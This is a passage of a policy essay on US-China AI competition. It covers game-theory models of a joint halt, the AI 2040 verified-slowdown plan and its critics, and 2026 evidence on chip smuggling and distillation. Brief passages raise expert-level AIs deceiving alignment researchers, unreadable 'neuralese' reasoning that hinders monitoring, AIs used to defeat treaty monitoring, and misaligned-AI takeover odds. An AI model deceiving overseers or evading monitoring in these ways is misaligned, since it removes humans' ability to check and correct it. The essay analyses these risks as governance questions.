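Either of two changes alters the game. In the first column below, both governments think the chance of catastrophe is 20%. In the second, the chance is still 5%, but the payoff is only 4 for winning and −4 for losing.

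| Result for the US | 20% chance of catastrophe | Less to gain by winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only the US builds | −10 | −0.7 |
| Only China builds | −26 | −8.3 |
| Both build | −18 | −4.5 |

In both columns, a country now does best to hold back if the other does, and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and Katzke and Futerman call their version a trust dilemma. With the original values, the game changes in this way when the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning was good, it would change at 1%. A leader can therefore prefer a joint halt without thinking that catastrophe is more likely than not. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10% or more.

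### How much trust a halt would need

A coordination game makes a halt possible, but each country has to trust the other. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is at least 44% likely to do the same. In the second column, it would need to be 84% sure that China would hold back, because it would gain almost as much by building alone as by holding back, and would lose much more if China cheated. A government that is only just persuaded of the danger would therefore need very good inspections.

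The essay is correct that, in this model, the penalty for losing has no effect on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but the penalty does affect how much trust is necessary. If it were 20 instead of 10, the United States would have to be 55% sure of China in the first column, up from 44%. People who fear Chinese domination can therefore agree that a joint halt would be best and still have good reason to demand stricter checks.

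The two countries may also value victory differently. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and winning or losing matters as much to the United States as in the original table but less to China, as in the second column. China would accept a joint halt, but the United States would build regardless of what China did, and China would then do better to build too. Both countries would be racing, although only one of them had preferred a race. So Chinese investment in AI is weak evidence that Beijing would refuse an agreement.

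Other assumptions could make restraint easier or harder. If the second system also had an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk with two builders would be 36%. For a country whose rival was already building, building would then be worth −32.4 and holding back −26, so it would do better to stop even if its rival continued. But a reader of the essay pointed out that leaders might value winning more than the model suggests. Superintelligence might cure ageing, so a leader could see it as the difference between dying and living more or less indefinitely.

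### Repeating the decision

Real governments can change course when they see what their rivals are doing. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that go slowly until one of them accelerates, after which both race permanently. The country that accelerates first gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Otherwise, both end up racing on equal terms.

In the model's earlier example, both countries raced because accelerating alone was worth 16 and the shared catastrophe meant a loss of only 10. With the threat of retaliation, and if AI brings the same benefits in the meantime at either speed, cheating no longer benefits a country when the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5%.

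A round here is roughly the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any month. If inspectors can expose cheating within a month, the agreement holds. If they need six months, there is a 74% chance that AGI will arrive first, and countries again have an incentive to cheat. Fast inspections can therefore make up for short timelines, up to a point. The forecasts that the AI Futures Project published in November 2026 leave less time for slow inspections.

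Repetition has the opposite effect in Root's models, which also include "wonder weapons", destabilising new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce. The two RAND papers probably differ because they let countries do different things to each other. Abraham and colleagues let a country punish its rival only by speeding up, which is damaging but not violent. In Root's models countries can also sabotage each other, so a longer game may bring more occasions for attack. If the critics of MAIM are right that sabotage mostly causes delay, the more hopeful result from Abraham and colleagues may be closer to the truth.

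The shared dangers that make cooperation possible in Root's last model accumulate over time. For example, a risk of 5% a year adds up to more than 14% over three years. With the values in the first table, a government that considered only the coming year would want to race, while one that looked three years ahead would prefer a joint halt.

The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend could also reduce the value of coming first. They think the race is driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In the model, if the American AI industry were more resilient, losing would do the United States less harm, so it could accept a halt even if it trusted China less. Winning would also be less valuable to China. But the United States would lose interest in racing only if China also became more resilient, and few American officials would welcome that.

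### Where the two countries' interests overlap

In another RAND paper, *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, Chase and Marcellino (2025) examine five problems that AGI could cause: wonder weapons, shifts in the balance of power, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability. They expect AGI to increase tension between the two countries. But neither government wants a misunderstanding to start a war, and neither can deal alone with terrorists who use AGI to design weapons or with autonomous systems that set off a crisis.

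RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) proposes working groups of specialists, small steps to build confidence, and talks that bring officials together with outside experts. It argues that cooperation will require "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" and that it should begin immediately.

Xiao and colleagues identify many of the same dangers in their essays. Xiao Qian worries that one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and that small groups could use AI to make biological weapons. Sun Chenghao proposes building on the two presidents' November 2024 agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons, first by asking Britain, France and Russia to accept the same principle. He thinks military secrecy and the difficulty of verification rule out much deeper cooperation on nuclear weapons for now. Qi Haotian is less hopeful about military AI. He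 expects neither country to make concessions on it, and warns that either could win the race and still end up less secure.

Scholars who attend such talks for years are probably more interested in cooperation than most officials in either country. Still, because they agree with Chase and Marcellino, some measures look realistic, such as the two countries warning each other about accidents and keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. The two leaders also agreed in May 2026 to open government talks on AI. But both countries could take all these steps and still build AGI as fast as they can.

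A halt would require each government to think the danger was high and to know that the other thought so too. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, but each believes the other puts it at 5%. With the values in the first table, each would expect the other to build regardless, and both would build. American and Chinese officials could therefore make a halt more likely by showing each other their risk estimates and the evidence behind them, even before they had anything to inspect.

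## July 2026: AI 2040, a scenario of a verified agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to describe how the American and Chinese governments could slow AI development together and check on each other. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen led the work and had the final say on its content. His co-authors were Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

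*AI 2040* assumes that the American government makes the choices it recommends. It makes no such assumption about China, whose leaders in the scenario act in their own interest and cheat if that benefits them. Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?* that the scenario treats the policy as a recommendation but its effects as predictions. *AI 2040* accepts that Washington probably won't try the plan, so pointing this out is no objection. It would be a serious objection if China would refuse the deal, or if the deal would fail even with a determined American president behind it.

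### The deal in order

In 2029 the president proposes international cooperation and China accepts. The first step is a public count of chips. Large data centre owners and their suppliers both declare what they have bought and sold, so a buyer who wanted to hide a purchase would need the seller to hide it too. The count starts with companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) Within a year it covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Analysts from many countries study the declarations, and each government sends inspectors to the other's sites.

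Meanwhile all new training stops for about six months. Companies can still serve customers with existing models, and each government fits devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training a new one. By the end of the year most other countries have joined what AI 2040 calls the Consortium.

The chips then move to licensed data centres that both governments can audit. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that new chips are the easier part, because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them. Inspectors at the factories make sure every new chip goes to a licensed site.

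The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to prepare. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo put the initial cost of the hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps another 0.1–1% on the price of each new data centre. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), also concludes that governments could verify limits on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It concludes that verification is much less promising for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the obstacles are political. An agreement of this kind could therefore limit armies' access to better AI without controlling how they use the AI they already have.

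In 2030 training resumes under two new rules. Companies must publish almost all their AI research, and no one may build a model above an agreed limit on capability. Both governments raise the limit together and by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train and sell models, but improve them mainly by using more chips, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't take back a published method. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the Consortium stops raising the limit. It spends the next five years using those AIs to work out how to align stronger ones.

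The last part is a plan in case the deal collapses, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where neither can easily defend them against the other. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips rather than lose them. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a longer summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, also mentions kill switches that each government would hold over the other's chips. The plan is meant to return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, so that a new race would be no faster than the old one. Unlike under MAIM, the two governments choose to make themselves vulnerable as a condition of an agreement.

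In *AI 2027*, only AIs could verify compliance with the treaties that lasted. The first year of Plan A relies on sales records, inspectors and fairly simple devices, all of which people can understand and check for themselves.

### How long a hidden project would take

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The governments could trace most of the others through customer records from Nvidia and from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

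Hamamoto points out that the scenario itself gives a slightly different figure, with each government confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. About 1% of chip sales cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Analysts find half of these chips in satellite images of data centres. To find the remaining 0.5%, both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

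The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. It gives a government's covert project about 500,000, in hidden chips. A defender of the plan, commenting on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says this is about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, which implies that a leading company had about 15 million.

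Two of the team's other estimates allow a rough check of how slow such a project would be. The team estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would be about 11 times slower. Lifland estimates that, in an all-out race, it would take about a year to get from automated coding to an AI capable of taking over. The slower project would therefore take about 11 years, close to Alexander's summary that a covert project would need more than a decade.

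The answer changes a great deal with the number of hidden chips:

| Chips in the covert project | What they could represent | Compute compared with a leading company | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1.5% of China's chips, if China has a tenth of the world's | 50 times less | About 15 years |
| 500,000 | The scenario's assumption | 30 times less | About 11 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% of the world's chips | 5 times less | About 3 years |

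The "decade" therefore depends on what the 1.5% is a percentage of. Alexander means that China hides 1.5% of its own compute, which would make the estimate fairly safe. If one government collected all the chips missing anywhere in the world, the deal would have to achieve its aims in about three years. This is unlikely, since many of those chips would be broken, scattered or in other countries, but it shows how much the estimate depends on an accurate count.

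Smuggling is one reason to doubt the count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of all the compute in China. Those chips would be only 0.3% of the 2029 total. But if China had a tenth of the world's compute in 2029 and a third of it had still been smuggled in, smuggled chips would make up more than 3% of the world's supply. They would not necessarily be hidden, since inspectors could find many of them in ordinary data centres. Still, the sales records would be least useful in China, the country that most worried American officials.

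Leaks could also help a covert project, because the plan requires everyone else to publish their methods. But the project's chips would wear out, and it would have trouble using the best legal AIs for research, since inspectors monitor how people use them. Spies would also have years to find it. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects, that the team remains substantially uncertain, and that more work could quite easily improve the analysis.

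### Publishing the methods and guarding the weights

Under Plan A, companies publish their algorithmic secrets but guard their model weights, whereas in the earlier scenarios they try to protect both. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, explains how this would work.

Research takes place in special data centres that keep two databases. One holds code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning, and the public can query it. The other holds the weights and some of the training data, and no human can read it directly. Outsiders can rent compute inside these data centres and run experiments on the newest models, much as a company's own researchers do. Separate data centres serve customers, who keep some privacy.

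A company that publishes its discoveries can't use them to stay ahead, so it has less reason to rush. The supplement's example is "neuralese", in which an AI reasons in a form that people can't read. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, but each company now has a reason to study neuralese in case a competitor develops it first. If everyone could see everyone else's work, a company that developed neuralese would make its own models harder to monitor and immediately lose the commercial advantage.

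Publication also removes most of the reason to steal algorithms. A company might still gain from being a few weeks ahead with a new method, and some knowledge is hard to publish, such as very large collections of training tasks. The team very roughly guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under this system. It puts the figure at about 47% if companies instead kept researchers and computers behind a security barrier and released only edited reports, and at 14% even if nobody could leave the site. The team thinks it is nearly impossible to protect algorithms from a leading state, so it prefers to limit how many new ones anyone develops.

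The weights are still worth guarding, because a covert project could use a stolen model at once and terrorists could use one to help make biological weapons. The research data centres therefore limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that speed a ten-terabyte file would take almost four months to leave. Alexander says stealing the weights would take decades, which would require a much larger file or a thief with access to only a small part of the connection. A copy of everything that leaves also goes into a public record, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

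### What the authors think will happen

Five of the six authors gave odds for each of the strategies they compared. Lifland also estimated how well each would go if the United States began it in early 2029. Hamamoto reports both:

| American strategy | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| Plan B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
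| Plan C+: domestic regulation without sabotage | 8–25% | 45% |
| Plan C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. In late July, Rodriguez and Cox gave a somewhat higher range of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". Kokotajlo told them that even with Plan A the chance of total catastrophe was roughly 15%, and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

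*AI 2040* also expects the deal to be fragile. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports its estimate of about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Lifland expects the slowdown to stretch the most dangerous period to about six years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the deal would have roughly a two-in-three chance of lasting through that period. A plan that gave governments six more years would still be valuable if it failed afterwards, provided that the failure didn't leave them worse off.

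### Stopping altogether, or relying on auditors

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement that would stop progress towards superintelligence until someone could show how to build it safely. Like Plan A, it would bring existing chips under monitoring, and governments could introduce it in stages. It would also restrict dangerous research, whereas Plan A makes companies publish their research. The MIRI team acknowledges that people would miss out on some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspectors might see sensitive information, but it thinks this is better than racing.

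A halt is easier to check than a slowdown. Inspectors only need to confirm that nobody is training large models, without having to understand the research or decide whether a new method is safe. The six-month pause in *AI 2040* works in much the same way. A halt also avoids having to control millions of AIs as capable as the best human experts, which is the riskiest part of Plan A.

The AI Futures Project is fairly sympathetic to a halt but doubts it would last. Alexander cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before breaking down. If a halt ended after ten years with alignment no better understood, the two countries would start racing again. A covert project would also matter more during a halt, because it would be improving its AI while everyone else had stopped. Under Plan A, the legal projects stay ahead of it.

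The choice between Plan A and a halt depends partly on whether expert-level AIs would help with alignment. If they would, Plan A uses the time better, but if they would hide their mistakes or deceive the researchers, a halt is safer, even if it lasts only ten years. MIRI's team could also argue that people can do safety research during a halt, though Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone would solve alignment in a decade.

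Another possibility is to keep research private and have auditors check it. Choussat and Khoja proposed relying on auditors in August 2026, and the AI Futures Project had considered a version in which American and Chinese auditors work inside the research sites and send out edited reports. Companies would probably accept this much more easily, since they could keep many of their discoveries private. But those discoveries would still give them an advantage, so they would have a reason to race for new ones and to persuade the auditors that a dangerous method was safe. A small group of overworked auditors would also be easier to fool than thousands of outside researchers. The AI Futures Project recommends full publication because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, but someone with the opposite worry could reasonably choose auditors.

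### The danger of stockpiled compute

Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the deal would make its own failure more dangerous. The Consortium holds back algorithms but lets companies keep adding chips. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who broke the deal could also immediately start using the collection of published methods that the Consortium had banned.

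Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan's answer to this is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Davidson doubts that it would work, because the victim would have to notice the cheating and destroy the data centres within days or even hours, while the cheating side used millions of expert-level AIs to defeat the monitoring.

He worries most that the victim of cheating would choose not to act. The fear of retaliation that deterred attacks in the Cold War would discourage a government from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by giving up its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the Americans would quickly rebuild. By then, these targets would make up most of the physical economy.

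The two countries also have different incentives. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20%. If both lost everything they had built under the deal, they would be left with stored chips in about the same proportions as before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China 8%. China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much, so Davidson concludes that it would have little reason to carry out the threat. By the same reasoning, an American threat would be more believable, since destruction would restore a ten-to-one advantage. The deal may therefore restrain China better than it restrains the United States, which could make it easier to win support for the deal in Washington and harder in Beijing.

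The AI Futures Project accepts part of the objection. Larsen argues in another supplement that building more data centres is a good idea only if faster scaling brings large benefits and compute can be reliably monitored and destroyed. These conditions summarise the disagreement fairly, but they are a lot to assume. Davidson's figures are uncertain too, because they extend one rule of thumb across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. But even if the explosion in 2040 took a month instead of a day, the victim would have to decide very quickly whether to destroy much of its own economy.

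Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could still allow more chips later, whereas it would be very hard to persuade them to destroy data centres they already had. This is a good argument for starting with a limit on chips, but the approach could also help a covert project. In the covert-project estimate, such a project falls behind in Plan A mainly because the legal projects have so many more chips. If legal projects advanced through algorithms instead, and even half of those algorithms leaked, the covert project would keep up much better. Davidson suggests reducing this risk through better security and algorithms that work only on very large numbers of chips. He leans towards limiting chips first but isn't sure, and he supports the basic idea of Plan A.

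### Who would decide what to forbid?

Other critics object that the deal contains no rules for settling disputes. AI 2040 describes in detail how governments would watch each other and how they could destroy each other's chips, but says much less about how a government that considered a training method unsafe would get another to stop using it. In one episode the Consortium bans a method after most countries, weighted by their bargaining power, agree that it is dangerous. In practice the American and Chinese leaders would argue and threaten each other until one gave way.

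This matters because most violations would probably be small or debatable. No government would destroy its own data centres because a foreign company had gone slightly over a limit, so companies could exceed it repeatedly. Critics of MAIM worried about the same gradual erosion. The kill switches might allow smaller punishments, such as turning off a tenth of the offender's chips for a month, but the two countries would have to agree on a scale of penalties in advance.

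The team replied that it had debated how much structure to include, and that publishing research and making compute vulnerable would be an improvement even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. It also invited critics to propose something better. The claim of improvement is plausible, because governments that can see a problem are more likely to deal with it. But the team didn't explain why governments would sign. A US president would want to know what kind of dispute could lead China to switch off much of the American economy before agreeing to let it do so.

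Some critics also think the monitoring would restrict ordinary people more than governments. Only weaker models could run without recording what users asked, and companies could no longer release the weights of the most advanced models. If most work depended on AI, officials with access to those records could learn almost anything. The team answers that a few companies or one government would have even more power without a deal, and that Plan A would still work reasonably well with stronger privacy rules.

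### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Friedman argues that what makes the deal attractive to China would make it unacceptable to the United States. China gets American algorithms, time to catch up and a larger share of the world's compute. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment. Inspections can show whether each country is keeping an agreement, but they can't make both countries prefer it to having no agreement.

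Friedman also thinks AI 2040 gives each government the other's strengths. The American president suddenly controls private companies the way Chinese leaders can, and the Chinese state becomes open to outside auditors. In reality, Congress or the courts could delay or block an American commitment. Canada, Mongolia, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have their own demands. Friedman would begin with narrower steps, such as limited inspections of civilian data centres and joint tests for a few catastrophic capabilities.

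Kokotajlo has moved some way towards this view. He told Lawfare in August that he partly regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because it would be easier to pass and would make an offer to China more convincing. It might also slow Chinese companies, whose progress he believes largely depends on American progress. He was encouraged by a petition in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the government to be able to slow development and coordinate this with other countries.

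*AI 2040* gives two main reasons why China would agree. Chinese leaders would fear social disruption and loss of control as much as American leaders did, and China would be losing the race, so a guaranteed tie would be an improvement. The second reason is weaker if China is catching up, or if its leaders think it is. The team has replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does. That may be true, but then the two governments would rarely be most eager for a deal at the same time. That mismatch prevents a pause in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

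The summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing, which ended on 15 May 2026, gives a little evidence of where the two governments stand. *Money talks* (2026) lists AI governance on the agenda, together with access to chips, rare earths, Taiwan and the war in Iran. The leaders agreed to open government talks on AI, so an American president can raise the subject with China and get an answer. But one of the main questions about chips was whether Chinese AI companies could buy more powerful ones from Nvidia. If China's government is still trying to get closer to the lead by buying chips, it may not yet think it needs an agreement to avoid losing.

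Opening talks is also a very small step compared with letting foreign inspectors into data centres. AI 2040 doesn't expect China to accept such inspections until 2029, after three more years of alarming progress, so the summit can't prove it wrong. The AI Futures Project's own November forecasts, which put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies slow down, are a bigger problem for the timetable. If the monitoring devices take two years to develop, they would arrive too late. The two governments would have to begin with declarations, inspectors and a pause in training, and agree to them while their talks on AI were still new.

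## 2026: How the assumption of theft compares with events

*AI 2027* puts China about six months behind the leading American company in mid-2026, with 12% of the world's AI compute. Both figures were fairly close to later estimates. In the scenario, China keeps up by using smuggled chips and stolen algorithmic secrets, and later steals a whole model. In 2026, American officials mostly accused Chinese companies of distillation, which no Chinese company tries in the scenario.

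Chinese companies could also have kept up through leaked secrets, stolen weights or their own research. Some of these routes have good public evidence, and others have very little.

### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary models, whose weights companies keep private. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. Kimi was the best open-weight model in the world, about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

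Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). It was then 52 days behind, and by 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better model comes out, so it is smallest on release day.

Other tests found larger gaps. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of its own. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated a model from DeepSeek. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

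| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best proprietary models | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | Seven months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models, April 2026 | About eight months |
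| UK AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese | Four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | DeepCent and OpenBrain, mid-2026 | About six months |

These results differ partly because they cover different models and skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, came out months before Kimi K3.1 Pro. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, but how much time that represents depends on how fast scores are rising. It is less than three months if the leader improves by 1% a month, but more than five if the tests are nearly too easy and scores rise by only half a percent a month.

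Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If an American company used a model internally for two months before selling it (an invented figure), a Chinese company three months behind its public models would be five months behind its private ones. That would be close to the six months in *AI 2027*, which presumably counts OpenBrain's unreleased models.

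### Less compute, shared among more developers

China's share of compute was also near the scenario's figure, or somewhat lower. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China had about 10% of the world's AI computing power and 18% of its AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The average AI chip in China would therefore be about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was lower still, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's total, as Epoch AI's median estimate suggests, including them would raise the share to about 7.5%. Chinese sources sometimes give much larger numbers. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes an academician who puts China at 21% and the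 United States at 46%, but these are shares of computing capacity in general.

The American advantage in AI compute is growing. The United States acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute between 2022 and mid-2026, and 78% in the first half of 2026. In *AI 2027*, China has a site by mid-2026 with enough electricity for the world's largest cluster of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) examines a real Chinese site, which has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre.

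In the scenario, one group of researchers also uses almost half of China's AI compute by that date. In reality, at least seven Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, were developing their own models. Each must have had far less compute than the scenario's DeepCent, yet the best of them stayed about as close to the Americans as DeepCent does. *AI 2027* seems to have underestimated how much a Chinese company could do with a small share of the world's chips.

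### No publicly confirmed theft of weights

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of China stealing the weights of a leading American model. The US government's most prominent accusations in 2026 were about distillation. When three US security agencies accused Chinese companies in September, the announcement published in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* described customers misusing access to American models and did not mention stolen weights.

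A theft could have happened without being confirmed, since a company might not notice it or might keep it quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that China had already stolen a leading model, and that half of such thefts would have become public by now. The lack of any confirmed case should lower their estimate to about 18%. Harris and Harris, who thought Chinese intelligence had penetrated every leading American company, would probably start with a much higher estimate and expect fewer thefts to become public.

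*AI 2027* sets its theft of model weights in February 2027, so the events of 2026 do not show that it was wrong about the theft. Before then, China's spies in the scenario take only algorithmic secrets and some code.

### Leaked secrets

The evidence about secrets is harder to interpret. Federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two companies in China, as Axios recalled in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). One prosecution can't show how common such leaks are, especially since an employee who explains a training method to a friend over dinner probably leaves no trail for investigators, unlike one who copies thousands of files.

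In June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected American companies to leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026 at the latest. It is unclear what evidence would show that he was right, because a Chinese developer that uses the same method as an American one might have learned it from a spy, a new employee or a published paper, or worked it out independently. Either constant leaks or very good Chinese researchers could explain the small gap between the two countries' models.

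This gap in the evidence is awkward because, in many scenarios, secrets are the main thing China steals before an intelligence explosion. Investigators may know much more than they have published.

### What is known about distillation

Much of the evidence about distillation comes from the people who did it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

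A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that the result of one expensive query could be reused many times. Once the American model has solved a difficult problem, the Chinese team can train on the answer as often as it likes. The Jamestown Foundation found more examples in dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026, and reports that the Chinese military and public security services use some models built partly this way.

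In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) says the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The methods included sharing premium subscriptions, using resellers and proxy networks, and removing identifying details from requests.

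This could be very cheap. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $250,000. The reported cost of training GPT-4 was more than 300 times that.

The detail makes the accusation more credible, but the agencies' public evidence is their own account. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) describes the White House's claim that Moonshot used distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model, and the public evidence for that claim is also the White House's own account. Distillation is an ordinary, legal technique, although OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competitors. The White House supports using it to make small, efficient models but objects to large-scale covert copying.

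### China's answer, and how much distillation explains

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States is extending an old story about Chinese theft to cover distillation, to prepare for new sanctions.

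The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

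These claims overlap more than they seem to, since one factor among several can still be the most important. There is reason to think distillation matters a lot, because China's models became more competitive as its share of new compute fell, and distillation is one of the few ways to get better training data without many more chips.

But it can't be the whole explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen, and Moonshot needed the chips and engineering skill to train a model that large. It also scored higher than any proprietary model publicly available before September. If Moonshot learned mostly from older American models, it must have improved on them. If it learned mostly from Fable 5.1, it had only 52 days to collect the answers, train on them and announce the result. That is possible, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of a model Moonshot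 already had, but it would take a very capable team.

Chinese companies also develop their own methods. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that efficiency is much more central to research in China than in the United States, largely because Chinese developers have fewer chips. His example is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which stores its weights as 4-bit numbers. These take up about a quarter of the memory of 16-bit numbers, which makes the model cheaper to run, though lower precision tends to reduce performance somewhat. American companies also benefit from this work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

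The advisory may help settle the argument. It asks American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. If the companies do this well and Chinese models fall further behind, distillation was probably very important. If Chinese models keep pace anyway, the two people who spoke to Reuters were closer to the truth.

### How well American companies guard their weights

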